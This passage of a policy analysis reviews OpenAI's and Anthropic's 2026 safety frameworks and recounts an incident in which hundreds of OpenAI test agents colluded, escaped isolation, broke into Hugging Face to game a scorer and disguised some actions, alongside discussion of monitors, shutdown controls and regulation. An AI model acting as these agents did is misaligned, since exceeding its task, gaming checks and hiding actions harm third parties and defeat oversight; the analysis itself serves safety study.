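| High, cybersecurity | Security controls | Safeguards against misalignment, if the deployment is large | Safeguards against misuse |
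| High, AI self-improvement | Security controls | Nothing further | Only the general duty to minimise the risk |
| Critical, any area | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same safeguards | The same safeguards |

Security controls mainly prevent theft of the model, while safeguards against misalignment protect people from harm caused by the model's own actions. Below the Critical level, OpenAI specifically required misalignment safeguards only for large internal deployments of models with High cyber capability. It had good reason to single out cybersecurity, because a model that could break out of a sandbox or get around its monitors might undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk.

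OpenAI also allowed for earlier assessment. If it forecast a severe risk before release, it would assess a version of the model from partway through training. OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that risk assessment "may take place" during development, which permits early assessment but does not require it. The company expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still working on the rewrite when it concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached that level.

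In the spring of 2025, Anthropic's policy covered more than it does now. It allowed the company to "deploy or store" a model only if the model was far enough from the capability thresholds or the stricter ASL-3 protections were in place. A dangerous model therefore needed protection even if the company only stored it. Anthropic had also promised to stop training at a certain point unless it could be sure of safety. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with what Semafor described as more flexible responses. Anthropic now has 30 days to publish a risk analysis, and a model in internal use can keep running while staff write it.

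### An attack that began in a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where much of the AI industry shares models and datasets. The break-in happened during a test of how well several models could exploit security flaws. Each agent was a copy of a model working through a task by itself with software tools.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused on the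 period from 7 to 13 July. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Redwood Research attributed roughly 5% to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some of those tasks may have had no solution. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to trick the automated scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. They assumed that it checked how an agent had found its answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

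The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join or tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, over 90% took part.

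#### Which rules applied

OpenAI's conditions for release did not apply to a research model that it never meant to release. Its requirement for large internal deployments seems more relevant. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, and the research model was comparable in scale. But it is unclear whether a capability test counts as a deployment. If it doesn't, tens of thousands of agents with deliberately reduced safeguards were subject to looser rules than the same model would have been if it were writing code for OpenAI's engineers.

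One could also argue that the research model had reached Critical. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that the agents had successfully attacked such targets, and nobody had even given them the goal. But OpenAI learned this only from the attack itself, which hundreds of agents carried out.

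Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. OpenAI's thresholds describe what "a model" can do. A developer that tests one copy at a time could therefore underestimate what many copies can do together.

#### The monitoring that was missing

Developers test models with good tools and few refusals, so a model may be more dangerous during a test than after release. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in this test. Adding them beforehand might have distorted the results, but a monitor can watch a model without making it less capable.

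*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They covered many of the company's most important training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), it makes the broader claim that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. Both claims rest on tests OpenAI ran after the incident. They may be optimistic, because its investigators had by then used what they learned from the incident to improve how well its monitors spot this kind of behaviour.

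Better monitoring might not have been enough, because staff had already seen several warnings. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cyber test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity took down an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders handling the problem had not understood why the messages mattered. On 8 July, the agents set up a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the failure to act on such signs as the main finding of OpenAI's technical report, and that seems fair.

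### How long people took to respond

Two other incidents from 2026 also show delays between an incident and its disclosure. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped from tests, in incidents going back to April. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the models had breached three companies. In the other case, the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June, and the government received notice on 10 September.

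| Incident | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Attack begins, 11 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, 16 July | 5 days |
| Hugging Face | Attack begins, 11 July | OpenAI connects it to its own agents, 20 July | 9 days |
| Hugging Face | Attack begins, 11 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model, 25 July | 14 days |
| Hugging Face | First alert from a security tool, 27 June | OpenAI makes the connection, 20 July | 23 days |
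| Hugging Face | Staff notice messages and internet use, about 26 May | OpenAI makes the connection, 20 July | About 55 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | Access, 18 June | Notice to the government, 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's tests | Earliest incident, April | Public disclosure, 30 July | 3 to 4 months |

The intervals measure different things. A company may know about an incident long before it tells the public, so the Anthropic figure is probably longer than the time it took to notice the earliest incident. The Medicare figure measures how long the government had to wait before it could act, regardless of what others knew.

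Even the shorter delays would be far too long for the fastest harms. The Code Red worm took just under 14 hours to spread, so a similar worm released on 11 July would have finished spreading more than eight days before OpenAI made the connection. If cases of a disease doubled every three days, they would grow eightfold in nine days. At that rate, an outbreak could grow from 10 cases to a million more than a month before 84 days had passed.

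The agents' cooperation also spread quickly, with more than 50 joining the message board within a few hours of the first message. If that took four hours, their number doubled about every 43 minutes, not much slower than Code Red. That growth could not have lasted long, because the agents could recruit only other agents that OpenAI had already started.

Victims can sometimes act before the developer contacts them. Hugging Face had published its own account and replaced some stolen credentials before OpenAI contacted it about them. But only OpenAI could switch off the agents, and finding them all took time. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every use of the research model and closely related models, but it then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

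European law might not have required anyone to report the incident sooner. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents begins once a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never put this model on the market.

#### Why the damage was limited

OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products, and the damage at Hugging Face was far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. This was partly luck, because the attack had mostly stopped by the end of 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents' test runs had ended, and the intrusion had produced little that helped them trick the scorer. Agents with more time or a more valuable target might have continued.

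OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and agents influencing one another. Its scale may have been rare, but agents behaved similarly on other occasions. In May, agents had used the internet without permission during training on unrelated tasks. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model used tools left behind from the earlier attacks to gain control of some of OpenAI's own systems. These cases suggest that developers should expect similar behaviour whenever capable agents get stuck on a hard task and can reach other systems.

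The incident gave OpenAI a chance to learn before anything worse happened, and the company calls it a warning shot. One of the outside investigators warned in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get". That could be true if more capable models learn to hide such behaviour or if later incidents do much more damage. But developers have reported several smaller incidents in a few months, which is at least some reason to expect more warnings about harm caused by AI agents, though they will only help if somebody acts on them.

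### Stricter rules for training

OpenAI changed its rules over the following months. It said in August that its new monitoring covers tests and reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The monitoring applies whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For Astra, it covers every use of the model with tools.

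OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This reverses the approach staff took on 27 June, when they let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

OpenAI described further measures in its November account of research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company no longer connects its frontier model training environments to the live internet, and it has built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on the team running the experiment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) adds that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet.

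If everything works, OpenAI can therefore stop a dangerous activity about an hour after its monitors first detect it, though the activity may have started earlier. At the rate assumed for the July message board, 10 cooperating agents would become about 26 in that hour. An hour is too long for a worm like Slammer, so automatic stops matter most for the fastest attacks.

OpenAI's new isolation has already failed once, on 20 September, when a research model in training got limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. The incident supports OpenAI's conclusion from July that isolation alone can't contain a highly capable model.

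Internal deployment is harder to isolate because employees want a model that can do their work. OpenAI's staff may give the model access to the internet, their messages, the company's code and parts of its infrastructure. At this stage OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on monitors that look for signs of the model sending confidential data out of the company or bypassing restrictions. A developer could reduce the risk further by giving each copy access only to the files it needs for its task, though this would make the model less useful to staff who want help with a whole project.

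#### Safety cases for training

Since September, OpenAI has also required safety cases before training continues. A safety case for release can rely on tests of a finished model, but training changes the model every day, so OpenAI asks for evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It accepts that this will delay releases.

The Preparedness Framework already listed five claims a developer might make to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. The July incident is evidence against all five for models and tests of this kind.

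| Claim | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| The model can't carry out harmful tasks by itself | Agents found unknown security flaws and broke into another company |
| The model's values keep it from causing harm in new situations | A few agents refused, but most of those active on the message board joined the attack |
| The model follows instructions that rule out harm | Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued |
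| People and other AI systems will detect and stop harm | The chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the test |
| The model has no way to act on the outside world | Agents reached the internet from environments meant to be isolated |

Before July, OpenAI could have made the last claim in good faith, since it had tested the sandbox. A good safety case should also explain what would limit the damage if the claim proved false. For example, a case that relied on isolation might have to show that monitors covered every test and that someone had the authority to stop a test immediately.

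The evidence can also go out of date. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. A safety case based on the model's behaviour at the start of that run would have been misleading by the end. OpenAI could repeat its assessment at fixed points in training, or whenever a monitor recorded a sharp rise in bad behaviour. With the second method, OpenAI would respond faster to a sudden change but miss behaviour that the monitors could not recognise.

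While its largest planned training run was on hold in August, OpenAI ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved. This was sensible, but a large run may produce abilities that a small one does not. The strongest case for going ahead with the large run would combine evidence from the small runs with a rule to stop if results began to differ from predictions based on that evidence.

Monitoring is reliable only if the model has not falsified the record being checked. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The changes were small and, in the cases they examined, aimed at fooling the automated scorer. The agents showed little tendency to alter their written reasoning, which is fairly good news for chain-of-thought monitoring. Still, the disguised actions give developers a reason to store action records where the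 agent can't reach them.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Most ways of preparing for a dangerous model, such as laboratory trials and software repairs, take months. If AI systems take over more of the research that produces new models, dangerous capabilities will arrive sooner, but trials and repairs may take almost as long as they do now.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving each of the company's researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical threshold is fully automated research. A model reaches it by either working as a superhuman research scientist or producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its earlier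 models, and its example of the faster pace is four weeks.

At that pace, three generations could appear in the 90 days allowed for repairing one flaw. A trial with eight weeks of laboratory sessions, like the one in Boston, would be two generations out of date by the time they ended.

Requiring the faster pace to last several months makes a false alarm less likely but delays the response. Three months at five times the old pace produce 15 months' worth of progress, so OpenAI would have to halt development only after much of the acceleration it was worried about had already happened. The test for a superhuman scientist could give an earlier warning, though it would be hard to tell exactly when a model had passed it.

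Anthropic has a lower threshold, for what it calls "dramatically accelerated progress". As Zinner explains, it requires a year of progress to equal two years at the baseline. The baseline reflects both the progress Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough by itself, because their work might still have to wait for experiments or computing power. Under Anthropic's policy, a model would also meet the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

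Anthropic's threshold can therefore apply long before OpenAI's, but it requires less. Anthropic plans stronger security and oversight once its threshold is met, whereas OpenAI would have to halt development at its own.

Acceleration affects the adaptation buffer less directly. Suppose open models reach a capability six months after the leading closed ones. If all developers began to work twice as fast, the gap would shrink to about three months. If only the leading developers sped up, open models would still arrive on their original schedule, and defenders would have more time to prepare for each capability. But the leaders would also produce new capabilities more often, so defenders might have to prepare for several at once.

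### Anthropic's announcement in November

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. The statement appeared in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In the passage that Zinner quotes, Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models.

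A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. It gave this judgement in the system card, the document describing the model and its safety tests, and added that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff.

Basing a decision on forecasts has one clear advantage, because benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after the faster research has taken place. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened in the past.

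#### What the evidence shows

METR published an assessment of Anthropic's pace five days before the announcement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR had about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

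A doubling relative to a two-year average sounds like Anthropic's definition, but it doesn't quite settle whether the definition is met. That average can include slow periods, whereas Anthropic also has to compare its current pace with the fastest sustained progress it made without much help from AI, which could require a greater increase.

METR had its own doubts, which Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The faster progress might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade and not extend to the messier work of real research. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the cause, and its best guess was that AI itself was responsible.

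Anthropic and METR had a similar disagreement about the summer. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that research had sped up by a factor of less than two. METR, which had seen the unredacted version, calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97. At that rate, a year's work produces only about 11 days less than two years' progress at the old pace, and nobody can measure research that precisely. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the twofold threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

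Outsiders can't resolve the question because Anthropic removed many of the figures from METR's public report, including some forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for applying Anthropic's policy, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

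His concern about competitors is reasonable, but it applies mainly to the methods behind the speed-up. Zinner points out that the prospectus gives no details of the models behind the forecast, the size of the expected speed-up or its timing. Anthropic could probably give a rough range and a date without explaining how to reproduce the result. Readers could then check the forecast later.

Investors have two reasons to be cautious about the announcement. A company selling shares benefits from warning about risks early, since shareholders may sue if it leaves one out. It also benefits if investors believe its research is getting faster.

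#### What Anthropic has to do

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop training or using its models. The company plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments that would include examining models' internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. It wants its staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. Its risk reports are supposed to describe progress on these plans.

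"Eyes on everything" addresses a real danger. Anthropic warned investors that as Claude does more of the company's work, Anthropic may lose sight of some processes, and people may find them hard to understand or control. But records are useful only if somebody reviews them in time. In July, OpenAI already had records of much of what its agents were doing, and its staff had seen some warning signs.

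AI systems that review the records can keep up with faster research, but they may share the faults of the models they monitor. Developers could reduce this risk by using reviewers with different training and having people check a sample of the reviewers' decisions. They would still need enough people to investigate serious alerts, and would need more as the research sped up.

On 10 November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision. Its plans would be easier to judge if each had a deadline and someone outside the company could report whether Anthropic met it.

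### Safeguards before building a model

OpenAI has since proposed a rule that would apply before a developer builds its next model. *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company dated 30 November, calls for limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable.

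For harms that begin in training, acting at this point is better than acting at release. Before starting tens of thousands of copies of its research model, OpenAI would have had to consider what the model might do. But a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it has to predict the model's abilities from smaller ones. A threshold set too cautiously could block a harmless model before anyone could show that it was safe.

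OpenAI suggests that the first limit should depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. It would compare models using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. Developers can measure perplexity throughout training and compare it across companies if they agree on the text. But perplexity mostly reflects what a model learns in the first phase of training, from reading large amounts of text. Later reinforcement learning can make a model much better at using tools or finding security flaws without improving its perplexity. The research model behind the July attack may have learned some of its cheating during reinforcement learning, so a limit based on perplexity alone could have missed it.

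## Whether the commitments hold under competition and law

The rules in these policies, including limits on what a developer may build, only work if the developer follows them even when a rival is about to overtake it. Developers write the rules, interpret them and can change them. Some policies also say when the developer may do less than it has promised.

### When a rival is less careful

Under its marginal-risk clause, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it acknowledges the change publicly, stays more protective than the rival, shares information to prove this, and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The reasoning behind such clauses is that one company's caution achieves little if another company is careless. A small example shows when that is true. Suppose two developers each release a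 model that adds an independent 2% chance of catastrophe in the coming year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.98² = 3.96%

If one developer holds its model back and its rival does nothing, the risk falls by about half, to 2%.

The example depends on the two risks being independent, which is more plausible for loss of control than for misuse. Each company's model may have its own faults from its own training, so one fewer model means one fewer chance of an escape. With misuse, a terrorist who cannot get help from one model may use the other. If the same people would succeed with either model, the chance of catastrophe is 2% whether one or both are available, so one company's restraint does not reduce it.

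Restraint could backfire if it made the rival more dangerous. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic argued that when a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. In the example, the rival's risk would have to rise from 2% to 3.96% to cancel the benefit of the pause. That could happen if the rival rushed to win the customers the first company had given up, or if it had depended on that company's safety research. But the rival might also feel less pressure to rush once nobody was close behind it.

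The conditions in OpenAI's clause are not equally strict. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards had kept its model's risk at 0.5%, for a combined risk of 2.49% from its model and its rival's. If OpenAI loosened those safeguards until its model's risk reached 1.9%, it would still be more protective than its rival, but the combined risk would be 3.86%, over 50% higher. Only the condition about overall risk would rule this out, and OpenAI has not said how large an increase it would consider meaningful.

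Anthropic deals with competitors in an appendix to its policy. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Amodei, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company could go years without a lead it considered significant. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which makes it harder to use the lack of a lead internally as a reason not to pause. OpenAI has to tell the public when it uses such an argument. Requiring both internal approval and public disclosure would give the best protection.

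### Who can overrule the safety staff

A company can also go ahead without citing a competitor. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone he designates) can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, since the group has no power to "filibuster". Only the board can reverse the decision.

It is normal for one person at a company to make the final decision and answer for the result. But the person who decides whether to release a model is also responsible for revenue. Board members can correct that person only if they hear about a disagreement in time, which means before release if the model's weights will be published.

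OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material, and may report suspected breaches of the policy. This allows people beyond the few who make a release decision to criticize it, but they cannot stop it.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Under its original 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It wanted this rule to make its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and it hoped other developers would copy it. It also expected that each threshold a model reached would help persuade governments and rivals to act, and that governments would be helping to provide safeguards by the time models needed ones too difficult for one company.

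When Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy in February 2026, it judged that the policy had achieved its intended effect on its staff and had encouraged other companies to adopt similar ones. To comply with its own rule, Anthropic had developed better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, at a reasonable cost.

Anthropic's hopes that depended on outsiders had mostly failed. Biology tests were inconclusive and laboratory trials were slow, so Anthropic had a weak case for asking everyone else to act. Governments had also shifted their attention to competitiveness and economic growth.

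Anthropic also expected to need some safeguards that no single company could provide. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND had concluded that this level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with plans it thought it could carry out alone. It had considered defining its future safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the purpose of the policy. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which the company grades itself on and does not treat as hard commitments. Its risk reports, due every three to six months, must address any gap between its actual safeguards and those it recommends for the industry.

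The obvious criticism is that the old policy already required Anthropic to stop if nobody could build a safeguard, and Anthropic removed that requirement before it had to follow it. Anthropic's own account of the classifiers strengthens the criticism, because it developed them when its policy made them a condition of launch. Missing a goal in the roadmap is embarrassing, but it doesn't delay a model's release.

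Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended such revisions before this one happened. (He is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.) Mature risk management could take decades to develop, so he suggested that AI companies publish their commitments, find the faults and improve them, as they would with early versions of a product. He thought critics should worry less about a lack of rigour than about whether companies kept revising their policies and eventually resolved the open questions.

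That is a good standard for tests and thresholds, where the first attempts were largely guesses, but it is less convincing for a promise to stop. Much of what Anthropic learned between 2023 and 2026 was that governments were slow and that it would be pausing alone. Both suggest that a pause would set the company back more and achieve less, but neither makes it safer to continue. Still, a company that expects to break a promise does less damage by openly withdrawing it beforehand than by ignoring it later, and readers of the new reports can at least see which protections are missing.

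### Astra and the rule for Critical models

OpenAI kept its equivalent rule in the Preparedness Framework. The rule, which Astra tested, requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had not yet classified Astra when it paused some work on the model on 7 August 2026, but it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. The pause covered only work that did not meet the company's new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights. OpenAI also planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model's cyber abilities before deployment.

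Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called the pause one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development over security concerns. But according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was still working to make Astra generally available and did not think keeping powerful models to "a chosen few" was a good strategy.

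On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, with wider access planned over the next few days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but a small group of testers can use the full cyber capabilities.

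#### How far OpenAI followed its own text

The release came 27 days after the first announcement and two days after the classification. This is not automatically a breach, because the rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and the company had been strengthening its safeguards since before 7 August. If it had settled on a Critical standard by 1 September, it could have made the classification and continued working on the same day.

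Outsiders have no published standard to compare this with. The framework's appendix gives examples, but not a definitive list, of the safeguards and security controls OpenAI expects for High models. It has nothing similar for Critical models. OpenAI therefore had to write the standard, decide whether its safeguards met it and approve the release, all within a few weeks.

The scope of the halt is also unclear. "Further development" could mean only work on the model that reached Critical, or also more powerful models that build on the same methods. OpenAI's partial pause in August was more cautious than the text required for a model it had not yet classified. But because the tests are so uncertain, the rule should arguably apply as soon as a model might be Critical. In that case, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had specified the standard.

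OpenAI departed more clearly from its stated plan to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The plan was worded as an expectation, not a promise, so it is hard to enforce, but it mattered because the update was the natural place to say what a Critical model needed. When OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August, version 2 was sixteen months old. The company had committed to review the framework at least once a year but only to "potentially" update it, so it could have carried out every review and still reached Critical without an update.

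OpenAI seems to have partly fulfilled the rule's purpose. It recognised the danger before release, accepted some disadvantage by restricting its own work, and kept the most dangerous abilities from the public. Whether it complied with the rule's exact wording depends on a safeguard standard that nobody outside the company can check.

A rewritten framework could fix this by defining Critical safeguards, specifying exactly which work must stop and requiring someone outside the company to confirm that it can resume. A rewrite could also weaken the rule. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on changes to the framework, as it does on releases, so it could relax a requirement shortly before a model had to meet it. Publishing any change several months before it takes effect would make that harder.

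OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, though the report is disputed. Whether or not the report is accurate, OpenAI's framework would not have prevented such a decision. It makes leadership responsible for providing resources, but it sets no minimum staffing level and does not protect any team's independence.

### Restraint that no threshold required

Some of the most expensive decisions of 2026 had little to do with capability thresholds. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a problem with how the model tended to behave, while OpenAI's thresholds measure capabilities. The company's training pauses in August and September followed security incidents or concerns about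 monitoring.

Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model although no incident had prompted it to. On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text, would start in January 2027 instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and would wait longer if necessary.

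When Anthropic delayed its next model, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was replacing outside software with its own. These numbers come from Anthropic and are little evidence of how serious the problems were, but reassigning so many technical staff suggests that the company wanted more than a better image.

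If Anthropic's lead over its nearest American rival were three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of it. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for this reason. Anthropic's rivals did not seem to be waiting. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking account of his announcement, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November.

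Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day it announced the delay, according to a CNBC report cited by Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*. One day's trading doesn't show why people bought the shares, and a longer delay might have had a different effect. Still, the rise is some evidence against the idea that a listed company can never afford to delay a release.

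These decisions are good evidence that developers sometimes give up time and money for safety, but weaker evidence that they will follow their policies, because the companies could have gone ahead without clearly breaking those policies. Anthropic, for example, paused when its rules no longer required it to. The public record is also biased, because companies announce their pauses but have little reason to announce that safety staff recommended a pause and were overruled.

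### What the law adds

Legislators have turned some voluntary practices into legal duties. Most of the new rules require a company to explain its practices, and none of the rules in the table requires it to get an authority's permission before a release.

| Measure | Main duties | What happens if the company fails | Can it stop a release beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No |
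| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeated violations | No |
| EU AI Act (enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026) | Assess and reduce systemic risks; protect the model; report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall | No advance approval, but the Commission can take a model off the market |
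| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty | No |

The most important addition in California's SB 53 is that large developers must follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer breaks its own rules, the state's attorney general can sue. The developer can change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. Both provisions could reveal problems before release.

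The duty applies to the document the company files under the law, which may not be its best-known policy. OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic's is the Frontier Compliance Framework. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic has shown it will write one document for the law and another "for real". A company can have honest reasons for keeping two documents, since a legal filing needs precise duties and a voluntary policy can be more ambitious. But if OpenAI's promise to halt appeared only in its Preparedness Framework, California might be unable to enforce it.

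For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, a $1 million fine equals about ten minutes' revenue, while a fine of 3% of annual sales equals about 11 days'. The $1 million fine is unlikely to deter a company from releasing a model, though the prospect of a public lawsuit for breaking its own safety rules might.

New York came closer to a binding rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In negotiations with the governor, legislators dropped this ban and made the law more like California's. The original wording would have left courts to decide what was unreasonable, probably after the fact, but it would have made releasing such a model unlawful even if the company had followed all its own procedures.

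The European Commission has the strongest powers in the table. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require the company to reduce a serious systemic risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn. A withdrawal could come too late if the weights have been published or an attack happens quickly. The threat of withdrawal might still make a developer more careful beforehand, particularly if it depends on European customers.

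The White House accord, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, covers several of the leading American developers but is the weakest legally. Amodei welcomed it but, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports, argued that the public would be in danger if even one company broke its voluntary commitments. In terms of the earlier example, five careful signatories can't remove the 2% that a sixth adds.

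### Amodei's proposals

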